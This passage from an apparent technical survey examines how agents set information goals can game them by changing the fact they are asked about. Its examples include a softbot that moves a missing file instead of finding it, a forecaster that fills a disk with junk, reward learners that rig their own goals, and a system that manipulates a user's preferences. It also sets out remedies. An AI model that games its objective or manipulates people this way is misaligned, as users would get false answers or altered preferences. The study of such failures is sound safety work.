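Whether an agent may force a fact into a known state depends on why someone wants to know it. A surgeon who asks whether a scalpel is sterile is generally about to use it, and would be happy for the nurse to sterilise it and say "Yes". An investigator who asks the same question after a patient has caught an infection wants to know what state the scalpel was in. If the nurse sterilises it first, the answer is useless and the evidence may be gone. A planner that receives only the goal "know whether the scalpel is sterile" cannot tell these cases apart.

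Smith and Weld advise choosing between sensing and acting by comparing the resources each requires. This advice is sound for the surgeon, but it shouldn't be applied to the investigator's request, because sterilising can't replace looking there, however much it saves.

### Paying a learner to be certain

An agent that learns from reward needs no planner that reasons about knowledge in order to make this mistake. The standard model for learning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent gets observations that only partly reveal the state, and its reward depends on the true state and the action it takes. The reward it expects in a given belief state b is then an average,

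r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a),

with the sum taken over the possible states.

An average of this kind cannot reward certainty itself. Suppose a file is in either /papers or /drafts, and we want to give the agent one point for knowing which. The agent should get the point whether it is sure of /papers or sure of /drafts. Each state must then be worth one point, so an agent that thinks the two equally likely also expects one point. The designer can avoid this by adding an action that reports an answer and scoring the report, as in the example where a wrong report loses a point, or by making the reward depend on the belief state.

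Araya-López, Buffet, Thomas and Charpillet developed this idea in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010). A natural reward of this type, for N possible states, is

ρ(b) = log₂ N − H(b),

which is zero when all the states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain. The difficulty was computational. Many methods for solving POMDPs rely on the fact that the best achievable value is a convex function of the belief state, so that they can approximate it from below with a collection of flat pieces. Araya-López and colleagues showed that the value stays convex if the reward is convex, as this one is, and that existing methods can therefore be adapted to it with a bounded error.

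Such rewards suit tasks in which the agent can only choose where to look. A camera that follows a car can turn to keep it in view, but turning the camera doesn't move the car. If the agent can also move what it is looking for, it gets the reward whether it becomes certain by finding the object or by moving it to a known place.

With 16 directories, ρ starts at 0 and reaches 4 when the agent is certain. After one failed listing, it is only about 0.09. Suppose the agent collects ρ after each of 20 steps. An agent that moves the file on its first step collects 4 points at each step, or 80 in all. An agent that searches collects about 55.7 on average. The gap comes entirely from how soon each agent becomes certain, so moving the file scores higher even without a separate penalty for each command.

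A learner can find the higher-reward behaviour by trial and error. If it tries the move command once and its reward jumps to 4, the learning rule makes that command more likely in future. The rule reinforces whatever came before the reward, whether the certainty came from a listing or a move. An agent that started out by listing directories might keep doing so for a long time, because listing is also rewarded. It would change only when its exploration happened to include the move. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence about which behaviour the objective rewards most.

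### Agents trained to reduce surprise

Around 2020, researchers deliberately built learning agents that reduced uncertainty by controlling their surroundings. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) observe that living things struggle to keep an orderly niche in a disruptive world, and propose that the same struggle could produce useful behaviour in an artificial agent with no other reward.

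Their method alternates between two kinds of learning. The agent fits a density model, which estimates how probable each stimulus is given the agent's experience, and it learns to behave in ways that lead to stimuli to which the model assigns higher probability. The surprise of a stimulus s is −log₂ p(s), so a stimulus with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. If the model is accurate, the average surprise equals the entropy of what the agent encounters. The agent can lower its average surprise by improving the model, but once the model is accurate, it can only do so by making its experience more regular.

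Berseth and colleagues report that agents trained this way, without any reward specific to the task, could play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over and escape enemies in a maze. Tetris shows why this might work. Blocks fall from the top of the screen, and a row disappears when it is complete. Clearing rows keeps the game predictable, because a nearly empty board comes up again and again, while a tall, jagged pile is likely to be new each time. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding surprise reduction to an ordinary task reward could speed up learning.

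*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies this combination to energy pricing. The agent's reward is its usual energy reward plus a weighted SMiRL reward, and a weight of about 0.12 worked best in simulations. The combined agent produced steadier energy use throughout training than the same learning algorithm without the extra term, and its final policy left the environment more stable. An energy manager may well want steady demand, but this reward would be a poor choice for a researcher studying how people use power, because the agent does better when their behaviour is easier to predict.

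SMiRL rewards an agent for encountering little that surprises it, so an agent that sees only part of its surroundings could do well by staying somewhere dull while the rest of the world changed out of sight. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart and colleagues instead have the agent model the hidden state of its surroundings, including the parts it can't currently see, and reward it for making the states it estimates less spread out over time. The agent has to gather information to reduce its uncertainty about the present, and control its surroundings to make the future more predictable.

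One test environment has an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle, which stops it permanently. An agent that stayed in the empty room would see nothing surprising but would remain uncertain about the particles. The trained agent found the particles and stopped them.

The authors intended this, and their agent has not misread anyone's question. Still, the example complicates the contrast between finding out and bringing about. The softbot that moves aips.tex never learns where the file was, but the tagging agent has to find a particle before it can stop it. Its answer about where the particle is at that moment is therefore a discovery. It can also correctly say where the particle will be in an hour, but only because it has stopped the particle there.

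## Tying the question to a moment or to a fact that actions cannot change

An agent that stops a particle determines where the particle will be from then on, but not where it was a minute earlier. One family of remedies for inversion of fit uses this fact by rewriting the information goal so that it concerns something the agent's actions cannot change, such as the past or the laws that govern its surroundings.

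### The value when the user asked

*Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) introduced a goal annotation called "initially", which PUCCINI later used. The goal satisfy(P) concerns the end of the plan. The goal initially(P, tv), where tv is a truth value, requires the agent to know by the end whether P was true when it received the goal. In the missing-file example, the softbot must know by the end which directory held aips.tex when the user asked.

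Moving the file cannot meet this goal, because it changes only where the file is afterwards. It also makes the goal harder to meet, since changing a fluent, in Golden's words, "only obscures the initial value". PUCCINI enforces the rule with causal links, which record that one step of a plan relies on the effect of another. For an "initially" goal, it adds a link that begins at the start of the plan. If a step would change the fluent before the softbot has read it, that step threatens the link, and the planner must remove the threat, for instance by scheduling that step later. Bonet and Geffner's copy of p, which no action can change, serves the same purpose in a planner that handles only goals about the final state.

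Some ordinary requests make no sense without such a reference to the past. "Find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it to kr.tex" would otherwise require one file to have both names at the end. Two of the ten goals on which Golden tested PUCCINI needed the "initially" annotation. PUCCINI solved each with three commands, while its predecessor XII, which lacked the annotation, could solve neither.

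In *Acting on information* (1999), Golden says that information goals are "inherently temporal". A question about a fluent needs two times, one at which to take the value and one at which the answer is due, and he assumes that people usually mean "tell me as soon as possible the value it has now". He writes such a goal as a formula whose left side is about the initial situation, s₀, and whose right side is about the final situation, sₙ. In this notation, the request for aips.tex becomes, for every directory d,

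in.dir(aips.tex, d, s₀) ⇔ contains-line(d, out, sₙ).

The output must contain the line "/papers" if, and only if, the file was in /papers at the start. Golden illustrates the need for "only if" with a list of people whose email the user wants to block because they once sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. If the formula required only that every such sender be on the list, a list of everyone who had ever written to the user would satisfy it.

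The time stamps also fix the problem with the plain "if" that Humberstone had to avoid. Swapping the tubs does not help the lazy detective make "my notes match the cart as it was at noon" true, because the cart's state at noon is in the past and only the notes can change.

Planners whose goals don't specify a time can still meet a request to find something by creating it. In *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, Shaked and Weld (2003) give a softbot the goal of finding a PDF file, expressed as the existence of a file named *.pdf. The softbot could reach this goal by renaming some other file to newfile.pdf. In a longer example, the softbot has found a file called paper.tex and a directory it hasn't yet searched. A planner might choose to produce paper.pdf from paper.tex instead of searching the directory, because producing it is unlikely to require any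 sensing. Shaked and Weld treat this as sensible planning, and it is sensible for someone who needs a PDF of the paper, but someone who has lost a PDF would get a new file in place of the missing one. An "initially" goal would exclude both plans, since neither newfile.pdf nor paper.pdf existed when the user asked.

### Scoring the original location

An objective that uses numbers can refer to the past in the same way. Let X₀ be the directory that held aips.tex when the user asked. The agent earns the information it gains about X₀,

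I = H(X₀) − H(X₀ | what the agent has observed).

If a file is equally likely to be in any of 16 directories, an agent that lists them until it knows the location gains all 4 bits of information. An agent that runs the move command gains none, because the command succeeds silently wherever the file was and leaves all 16 answers equally likely.

| Directories | Information from a full search | Average number of commands | Information per command | Information from moving the file |
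|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 2.25 | 0.89 bits | 0 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 8.44 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits | 16.47 | 0.30 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 50.49 | 0.13 bits | 0 bits |

When the agent was rewarded for certainty about the file's current location, moving the file became more attractive as the disk grew. Here moving it earns nothing on a disk of any size, so even a small penalty outweighs the benefit. The size of the disk affects only whether the agent searches. If each bit earns one point and each command loses 0.4, a full search of 16 directories earns 4 points and loses about 3.4, so the agent searches. With 32 directories, it would earn 5 and lose about 6.6, so the agent does nothing and can only report that it doesn't know. This is a better way to fail, because the user can see that she has no answer.

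The agent calculates this score from its own beliefs, so a mistaken model could make it certain of the wrong directory and still earn it 4 bits. During training, a designer who hid the file herself can check the agent's beliefs. She asks the agent for a probability for each directory and awards log₂ q + 4 points, where q is the probability it gave to the right one. An agent that spreads its probability evenly scores 0, one that is certain and right scores 4, and one that is nearly certain of a wrong directory loses many points. She has to check against her own record of where she put the file, because if she looks at the disk afterwards, moving the file scores 4 again. There is usually no such record for a user's disk, so the designer has to trust that the agent plans as it did in training.

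### Actions that only change what the agent knows

Logicians instead separate the actions that find something out from the actions that bring it about. They use the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, in which do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. To represent knowledge, they write K(s′, s) when, for all the agent knows in s, the actual situation might be s′.

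Building on Robert Moore's work, Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque gave rules for how K changes. If action a senses whether the fluent f is true, then K(s″, do(a, s)) holds exactly when there is some s′ such that

K(s′, s), s″ = do(a, s′), and f(s′) ⇔ f(s).

After an action a that senses f, the agent works out what a would lead to in each situation it considered possible, and drops those in which f differs from what it sensed. An ordinary action senses nothing, so the agent drops nothing. Scherl and Levesque proved that knowledge-producing actions change only K, the fluent that records which situations the agent considers possible.

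Suppose the agent considers 16 situations possible, s₁ to s₁₆, one for each directory the file could be in. If it lists /papers and the file isn't there, 15 remain. If it instead moves the file to /papers, it still has 16, from do(move, s₁) to do(move, s₁₆). The file is in /papers in all of them, so the agent knows where it is. But each began from a different situation, and the agent cannot tell which of those was the real one. Bonet and Geffner's belief states merge these 16 cases into one.

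A designer can use this logic to state the question about s₀, which amounts to adding "initially" to it. She can also limit the agent to knowledge-producing actions when it has an information goal. Scherl and Levesque's result then rules out inversion of fit, because no permitted action can change a file's location.

That guarantee covers the actions as the designer has described them, but real commands don't always fit their descriptions. *Robots, softbots, immobots* (Goldman and Baral, 1998) reports that at a 1997 workshop Golden gave the ls command as an example of an action that changes the agent's information about the world without changing the world. This is close enough for most purposes. But in Shaked and Weld's example, the softbot has to change its current directory before it can list a new one, so a softbot that could use only knowledge-producing actions would never get past the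 first directory. Other actions, such as dialling a safe's combination, both sense the world and change it. A designer can describe such an action as a sensing action combined with an ordinary one, but then a ban on ordinary actions would also ban it.

Golden later thought even the label on ls was inaccurate, because the command only produces text, and a separate program, called a wrapper, has to interpret that text and update the softbot's knowledge. His 1999 language therefore describes ls by the lines it outputs. Producing output also changes the world. This seldom matters, but it does if the user wants to know how much free space is left on a nearly full disk and the softbot saves its listings there as it works.

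### Facts that no action can change

Some facts stay the same no matter when someone asks about them. Golden calls these "simple observables" and gives the example that the string "foobar" contains "foo". An agent that has the goal of knowing this can't achieve it by changing the fact. Most of what people want to know can change, but researchers have designed agents whose only aim is to learn the laws by which their environment responds to them, which are similarly fixed.

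Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that collects no rewards from a teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. It considers many hypotheses about its environment, each of which predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions. Let w(ν) be the probability it gives to hypothesis ν, let w(ν | e) be that probability after it observes e, and let ν(e) be the probability of e according to ν, given the action the agent has taken. The agent's overall prediction is then

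ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e),

with the sum taken over the hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. For a single step, an entropy-seeking agent's reward is the surprise of what it observes,

−log₂ ξ(e),

while an information-seeking agent's reward is the amount by which the observation changes its probabilities,

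Σ w(ν | e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)].

The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both choose actions for the reward they expect over many steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two are equivalent when every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it predicts exactly one observation after each action. They behave differently when there is noise. Suppose a lever turns on a green light under one hypothesis and a red light under another, and the two are equally likely. Pulling the lever gives either agent a reward of 1 bit, once. Next to the lever is a television that shows one of 256 random patterns each second, as both hypotheses predict. Each pattern has 8 bits of surprise, so the entropy-seeking agent watches television forever. The information-seeking agent gains nothing from the patterns, because they don't favour either hypothesis, so it pulls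 the lever.

*AIXIjs* (2017) reproduces this in a simulated grid, where a tile next to the agent's starting position emits random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had designed the information-seeking agent to handle noise and shown that it also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

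In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that such agents should not cheat because "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". If the agent arranges for something to happen, it already knows what will happen and learns nothing from it. In the formula, when every hypothesis predicts the same result, w(ν | e) equals w(ν) and the reward is zero. Orseau says that an agent that aims to predict its future well, by contrast, might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect.

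*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares several kinds of agent that can alter their own inputs through a "delusion box". A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself high rewards. In the interview, Muehlhauser says the knowledge-seeking agent would not do this.

The missing file fits the same scheme if each hypothesis covers the initial state of the disk as well as how commands work. If the agent already knows how commands work, it has 16 hypotheses, one for each directory. Listing the directories shows which one is true. After a silent move, all 16 predict the same observations from then on, so the agent loses the 4 bits of information it could have gained. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore searches for aips.tex for much the same reason as an agent with an "initially" goal.

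The argument assumes that the agent cannot change its own memory. Orseau points out that the usual framework puts the agent's mind outside the world, whereas a real program runs on a computer in the world. He and Ring examined agents whose environment could read and write their memories, and he says it seems difficult for an agent to detect such changes. If a learner is rewarded each time it becomes less uncertain, and can erase a result from its memory, it can collect the reward again by rediscovering the result.

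Whether a fact is fixed also depends on what the agent can do. On many safes, for example, someone who has opened the door can set a new combination. A designer who treats the combination as fixed has to make sure the agent can't reset it.

### Moved files, lost traces and alarms

Golden explicitly allows an agent to change a fluent once it has determined the initial value. This lets the softbot find paper.tex and then rename it, but it also means that "initially" requires a correct answer about where a file was without requiring the agent to leave it there. If the move command reports which directory it took the file from, as some versions do, that one command gains all 4 bits, and an agent scored on the original location will use it. The softbot then correctly reports that aips.tex was in /old, but the file is no longer there when the user looks.

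Golden mentions combining "initially" and "satisfy" into what he calls a "tidiness" goal, which lets the agent change the fluent but requires it to restore the original value by the end. Moving the file and putting it back takes two commands, far fewer than a search, and does no harm unless someone needs the file in the meantime. A stricter designer could use the softbot's "hands-off" annotation, which forbids changing the fluent at all. Knowledge-seeking agents have no such restriction, because the formula contains nothing about the state in which they leave the disk.

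Looking for a fact can also destroy the record of it. Unix normally records when someone last read each file, and each new reading overwrites the old time. Suppose a user wants to know which of her drafts mentions a certain theorem and when she last read that draft. A softbot that opens the drafts first can no longer answer the second question. If its description of the read command includes the effect on the recorded time, the "initially" goal makes it look up the times before opening anything. If the designer left that effect out, the planner detects no conflict, and the softbot reports the time of its own search as the user's last reading. Describing the read command as a knowledge-producing action that changes nothing in the world would hide the same mistake.

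Changing the order of steps does not always help, because some tests use up the thing they test. Striking a match is a reliable way to find out whether it would light, and the answer is true of the match before it was struck. All these remedies except a ban on ordinary actions allow this test, but someone who wanted to light the stove with her last match would have preferred not to know.

None of them limits how much harm a search may do, either. Golden considers a safe with an alarm, where the agent should find the combination without trying every possibility. An "initially" goal about the combination would accept both plans. The designer still has to add penalties for harm, as she would for any other goal, but the penalties no longer have to make up for a reward that favours changing the fact.

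If a knowledge-seeking agent isn't sure what the alarm does, it has a reason to set it off, because doing so is informative. This is worse than an objective that merely leaves out the harm of setting it off. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent avoids inescapable traps because a trap would end its learning, but it has no reason to avoid damage to someone else that leaves it free to go on exploring.

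### Questions about now and next week

"Initially" refers to the moment the user asks, but people often care about the moment they get the answer. A driver who asks whether a gate is open wants to know whether it will be open when she arrives. If it was open when she asked and someone shuts it while the agent is checking, the answer to the "initially" question is still "yes". Golden's 1999 language avoids this problem by assuming that all changes result from executed actions, and PUCCINI's causal links can only reorder the planner's own steps. On a shared disk, a colleague might move aips.tex from a directory the softbot is about to search into one it has already searched. The softbot would then list 15 directories without finding the file and wrongly conclude that it must be in the last one, though the file wasn't there when the user asked and isn't there now.

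If the designer instead asked for the value at the moment the agent answers, the agent could meet the goal by shutting the gate and then reporting that it is shut. A past moment is safe only if it comes before anything the agent could have done to affect the answer. Even "initially" can fail this condition if the agent runs for months and can anticipate requests. For example, a softbot penalised for each command could move every file into /papers overnight and answer the next day's questions without searching, and each answer would be true of the moment when the user asked.

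Scoring each question by the information gained removes that incentive but can introduce the opposite one. The softbot now scores higher if it is ignorant when a question arrives, so it might shuffle the files at random overnight and gain bits by finding them again. An information-seeking agent that already understands the shuffle would gain nothing from this, because it would learn nothing about the laws from the outcome. But it also wouldn't get credit for finding a file that a colleague had moved at random, even though the user might want it to find that file.

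When a user asks about next week, there is no answer to look up yet. Knowing the laws lets the agent work out what will follow from each thing it might do. But if it can choose among those actions, it can pick one that makes next week easy to predict without changing the laws. The user more likely wants to know what will happen if the agent leaves things alone. To put that into an objective, the designer needs a causal model that separates the agent's influence on next week from everything else that will affect it.

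## Removing the incentive to influence the answer

A designer with a causal model can leave the softbot free to act and set up its score so that it gains nothing by changing the fact she asked about. She then doesn't have to forbid it from moving files or ask only about the past. To design such a score, she has to know how the softbot's actions affect it and which of those effects pass through that fact.

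### A diagram of the missing file

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such models as causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes its score, and structure nodes everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the arrow leads into a decision node, the agent observes the first node's value before choosing.

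The missing file needs five nodes. The decision is the softbot's plan, and the utility is its score. The other three are the file's original location, its final location and the softbot's report. If the designer checks the report by looking at the disk afterwards, the arrows are:

- original location → final location and plan → final location, because the file stays where it was unless the plan moves it;
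- original location → report and plan → report, because the report depends on where the file was and where the softbot looked;
- report → score and final location → score, because the designer compares the two;
- plan → score, because each command costs points.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when it stands to gain from its decision's effect on X in particular. To test for one, take an optimal plan, replace X with the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave everything else as the plan made it. The incentive exists if the expected score changes for every optimal plan:

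E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the score and X_d is the value X takes under d.

With four directories and one point lost for a wrong report, the optimal plan is still to move the file to /papers and report that it is there. If the file were instead where it would have been had the softbot only listed directories, the same report would be wrong three times out of four. So the softbot gains 3/4 of a point on average from its effect on the file's final location.

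Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The diagram shows which things affect which, but not by how much, so "admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers consistent with the arrows. If there is no such path, the incentive doesn't exist whatever the numbers are.

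The path plan → final location → score meets the criterion. So does plan → report → score, which is the path the designer wants, since the softbot should choose its plan to produce a good report. There is no arrow from the plan to the original location, so the softbot has no incentive to control that location. It would still do better if it could observe the original location before choosing a plan, so that location has what Everitt and colleagues call value of information. They define value of information only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, because an observation arrow from a variable it does affect would create a loop. In these diagrams, then, an agent can find out things upstream of its decision before acting and can bring about things downstream of it. The direction of fit can be inverted when the designer asks about something upstream and scores the answer against something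 downstream.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), makes a similar distinction using the example of a fitness tracker. Changes to the tracker's firmware or step count could benefit an agent by giving it better information for its decision, so the agent has an incentive for information. Any gain from changes to the wearer's physical activity is an incentive for direct control.

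The designer can remove the unwanted path by scoring the report against the file's original location, as an "initially" goal does. The arrow from the final location to the score then disappears. If the softbot also listed directories after moving files, there would be another path, plan → final location → report → score, and the criterion would flag a possible incentive whether or not one existed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion can't rank the incentives it flags and that the designer has to know the causal structure to use it.

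### Replacing the value that the agent influenced

The softbot's plan can affect everything that happens next week, so the designer has no independent value to score its forecast against. Suppose the user asks how full the disk will be on Friday because she may need to buy another one, and the softbot has other jobs to do on the disk until then. If the designer compares the forecast with the disk on Friday, the plan can affect the score by changing how full the disk is. The softbot can then score well by filling the disk with junk and forecasting 100%.

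Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to cut such a path out of the score while leaving the world as it is. The designer proceeds in four steps:

1. She marks part of the world as "delicate". Farquhar and colleagues use the word for things that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. Here it is the amount of data on the disk.
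2. In the diagram, she deletes the arrows from the agent's actions to the delicate part. She also deletes the arrows to it from the rest of the world, since the softbot might otherwise email colleagues and get them to fill the disk.
3. She chooses a default action, such as doing nothing, and works out what value the delicate part would have taken if the agent had done that.
4. She scores each action as if the delicate part had taken the default value, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

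Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, and Z(a) the value of the delicate part under a. The ordinary objective is the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), and the path-specific objective is the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)).

Suppose that without the softbot's interference the disk would be 70%, 80% or 90% full on Friday, each equally likely, and the softbot loses a point for each percentage point of error. Under the ordinary objective, the softbot loses nothing if it fills the disk and forecasts 100%, but loses 6.7 points on average if it honestly forecasts 80%. Under the path-specific objective, it loses 30, 20 or 10 points for forecasting 100%, an average of 20. It still loses an average of 6.7 for the honest forecast, which is therefore the better choice.

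Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default value. The most principled is to simulate how things would develop under a trustworthy default policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, for example that disk use grows by a point a day. The simplest is to assume that the delicate part stays as it is now. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

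This takes a lot of causal knowledge. On Friday the designer can see how full the disk is, but not how full it would have been if the softbot had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step, so she needs a simulator or further assumptions. They add that even a poor estimate removes the agent's incentive to tamper.

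For an information goal, though, a poor estimate still gives a poor answer. If the designer assumes that disk use will stay at today's 65%, the softbot does best by forecasting 65%. It leaves the disk alone, but the user learns only the designer's assumption. A designer who could work out Friday's figure accurately wouldn't need the softbot to forecast it. The method makes more sense for training. The designer can run a simulated disk with and without the softbot's interference, score many forecasts, and then rely on the softbot to forecast the same way on a real disk.

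Farquhar and colleagues first demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in it, and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. The designer can prevent this without choosing a penalty for pushing people, by scoring each action as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1.

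This agent does take the short way if the person has already fallen in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. But the same adaptation would be a mistake in a softbot that is supposed to report where a user left aips.tex. If the designer updated the default location before each command, a softbot that had moved the file by accident could report "/papers" from then on without penalty. For a question about the past, the designer has to set the default location once, when the user asks.

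### Effects without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to change something may change it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues show this on a simulated website, where neural networks recommend articles on ten topics to ten types of user. Users who click on their recommendations return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Every so often, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst. By default, this process gradually makes users' tastes more predictable.

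The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, and interests drift faster when that happens. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

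The method therefore protects only things that are "stable", meaning unlikely to come to harm unless someone is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves despite many competing influences, but they consider stability hard to prove. They also describe a case where stability fails because the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them. A file's location is stable if the softbot only lists directories, but not if someone has also told it to tidy the disk.

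Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make a similar distinction between the outcomes an agent intends and its side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he were getting the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for control incentives. Removing the path therefore stops the agent from changing a fact in order to score well, but the agent may still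 change it as a side effect, as Bob did when he destroyed Alice's car.

An objective can also fail to discourage manipulation by rewarding it as much as learning what the user likes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that scores 1 if the user watches what it shows her. She watches anything that suits her taste and anything addictive. The recommender can get the maximum score either by learning her taste or by showing her addictive content, so the objective gives it no reason to prefer the first. A designer who wants it to learn her taste has to add something that favors doing so.

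### Learning what someone wants

Learning what a person wants is an information goal, even though its subject is a desire. The desire has desire-like fit, but an assistant's record of it has belief-like fit, so if the record doesn't match the desire, the assistant should change the record. An assistant that is scored on satisfying whatever desires it records has a reason to record desires that are easy to satisfy, or to cause the person to have them.

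*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier and earns 10 points if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor earns 1 point if medicine is. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what he already believes about his parents.

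| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" from his mother | Chance of hearing "banker" from his father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| His parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

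A reward function is a rule that assigns a score to every possible course of events. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about the environment. If h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, R is a reward function and μ is a possible environment, this means that

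P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum is over the environments the agent considers possible. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows.

In the last row of the table, the child picks his career by choosing whom to ask. His influence is less obvious in the middle row, because asking either parent gives him the same odds. But if his mother would say "banker" and his father "doctor", he would become certain of a different career depending on whom he asked. The environment can't make both careers the right one, so he can't be learning a fact about the environment, and his choice of parent partly determines the answer.

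Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, usually with more possible environments, that gives the agent the same expected reward functions and so the same optimal behaviour. For the middle row, the construction uses mixtures of the two reward functions. If the parents disagree, the correct function is half banker and half doctor. If both say "banker", it is 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function. Hearing "banker" from one parent makes these two cases equally likely, and they average out to exactly the banker function. This reproduces the child's behaviour, but a child asking for career advice is not really trying to find out which mixture is correct.

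An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent whose colour depends on a coin toss. It earns a point if its colour wins, but before the toss it can choose to swap the goals, so that it earns the point if the other colour wins. Swapping leaves the chance that it will aim for a white victory at 1/2, but the agent then always plays one side while scoring points for the other. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

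An agent with a riggable process may choose an option that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that in the last row, asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. He still asks her, because he then becomes a banker and earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking his father would make him a doctor with 1 point. Yet asking his father scores higher under both reward functions, since it avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an optimal agent never does it under an unriggable process. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some average-preserving relabelling of its reward functions would lead the optimal agent to make such a sacrifice.

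They tested these agents in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, a parent on either side and a penalty of 0.1 points per turn. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be correct, so it went for the money and gave itself an expected score of 4.9. Its score by the correct reward function was −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", it asked her anyway, because it couldn't treat the banker reward function as correct until it received her answer. It scored 9.5, while an agent that acted on the information it already had scored 9.9.

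Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If it has to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Farquhar and colleagues later interpreted this method as a special case of path-specific objectives.

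In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user types it correctly. The question is meant to reveal whether the user knows the password, but the reward gives the algorithm an incentive to make the answer "yes" by telling them what it is.

### Preferences that the system changes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a correct reward function to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of the system that is trying to satisfy them. In its model, the way a person currently evaluates things is a part of the state of the world that the AI system can affect.

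In one example, an AI system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates such exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If the objective is to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, three rounds of exposure score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than doing nothing scores. Over any period longer than two rounds, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which leaves him satisfied only because the system changed what he wants.

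Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system may change her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The objections of her earlier selves count for nothing |
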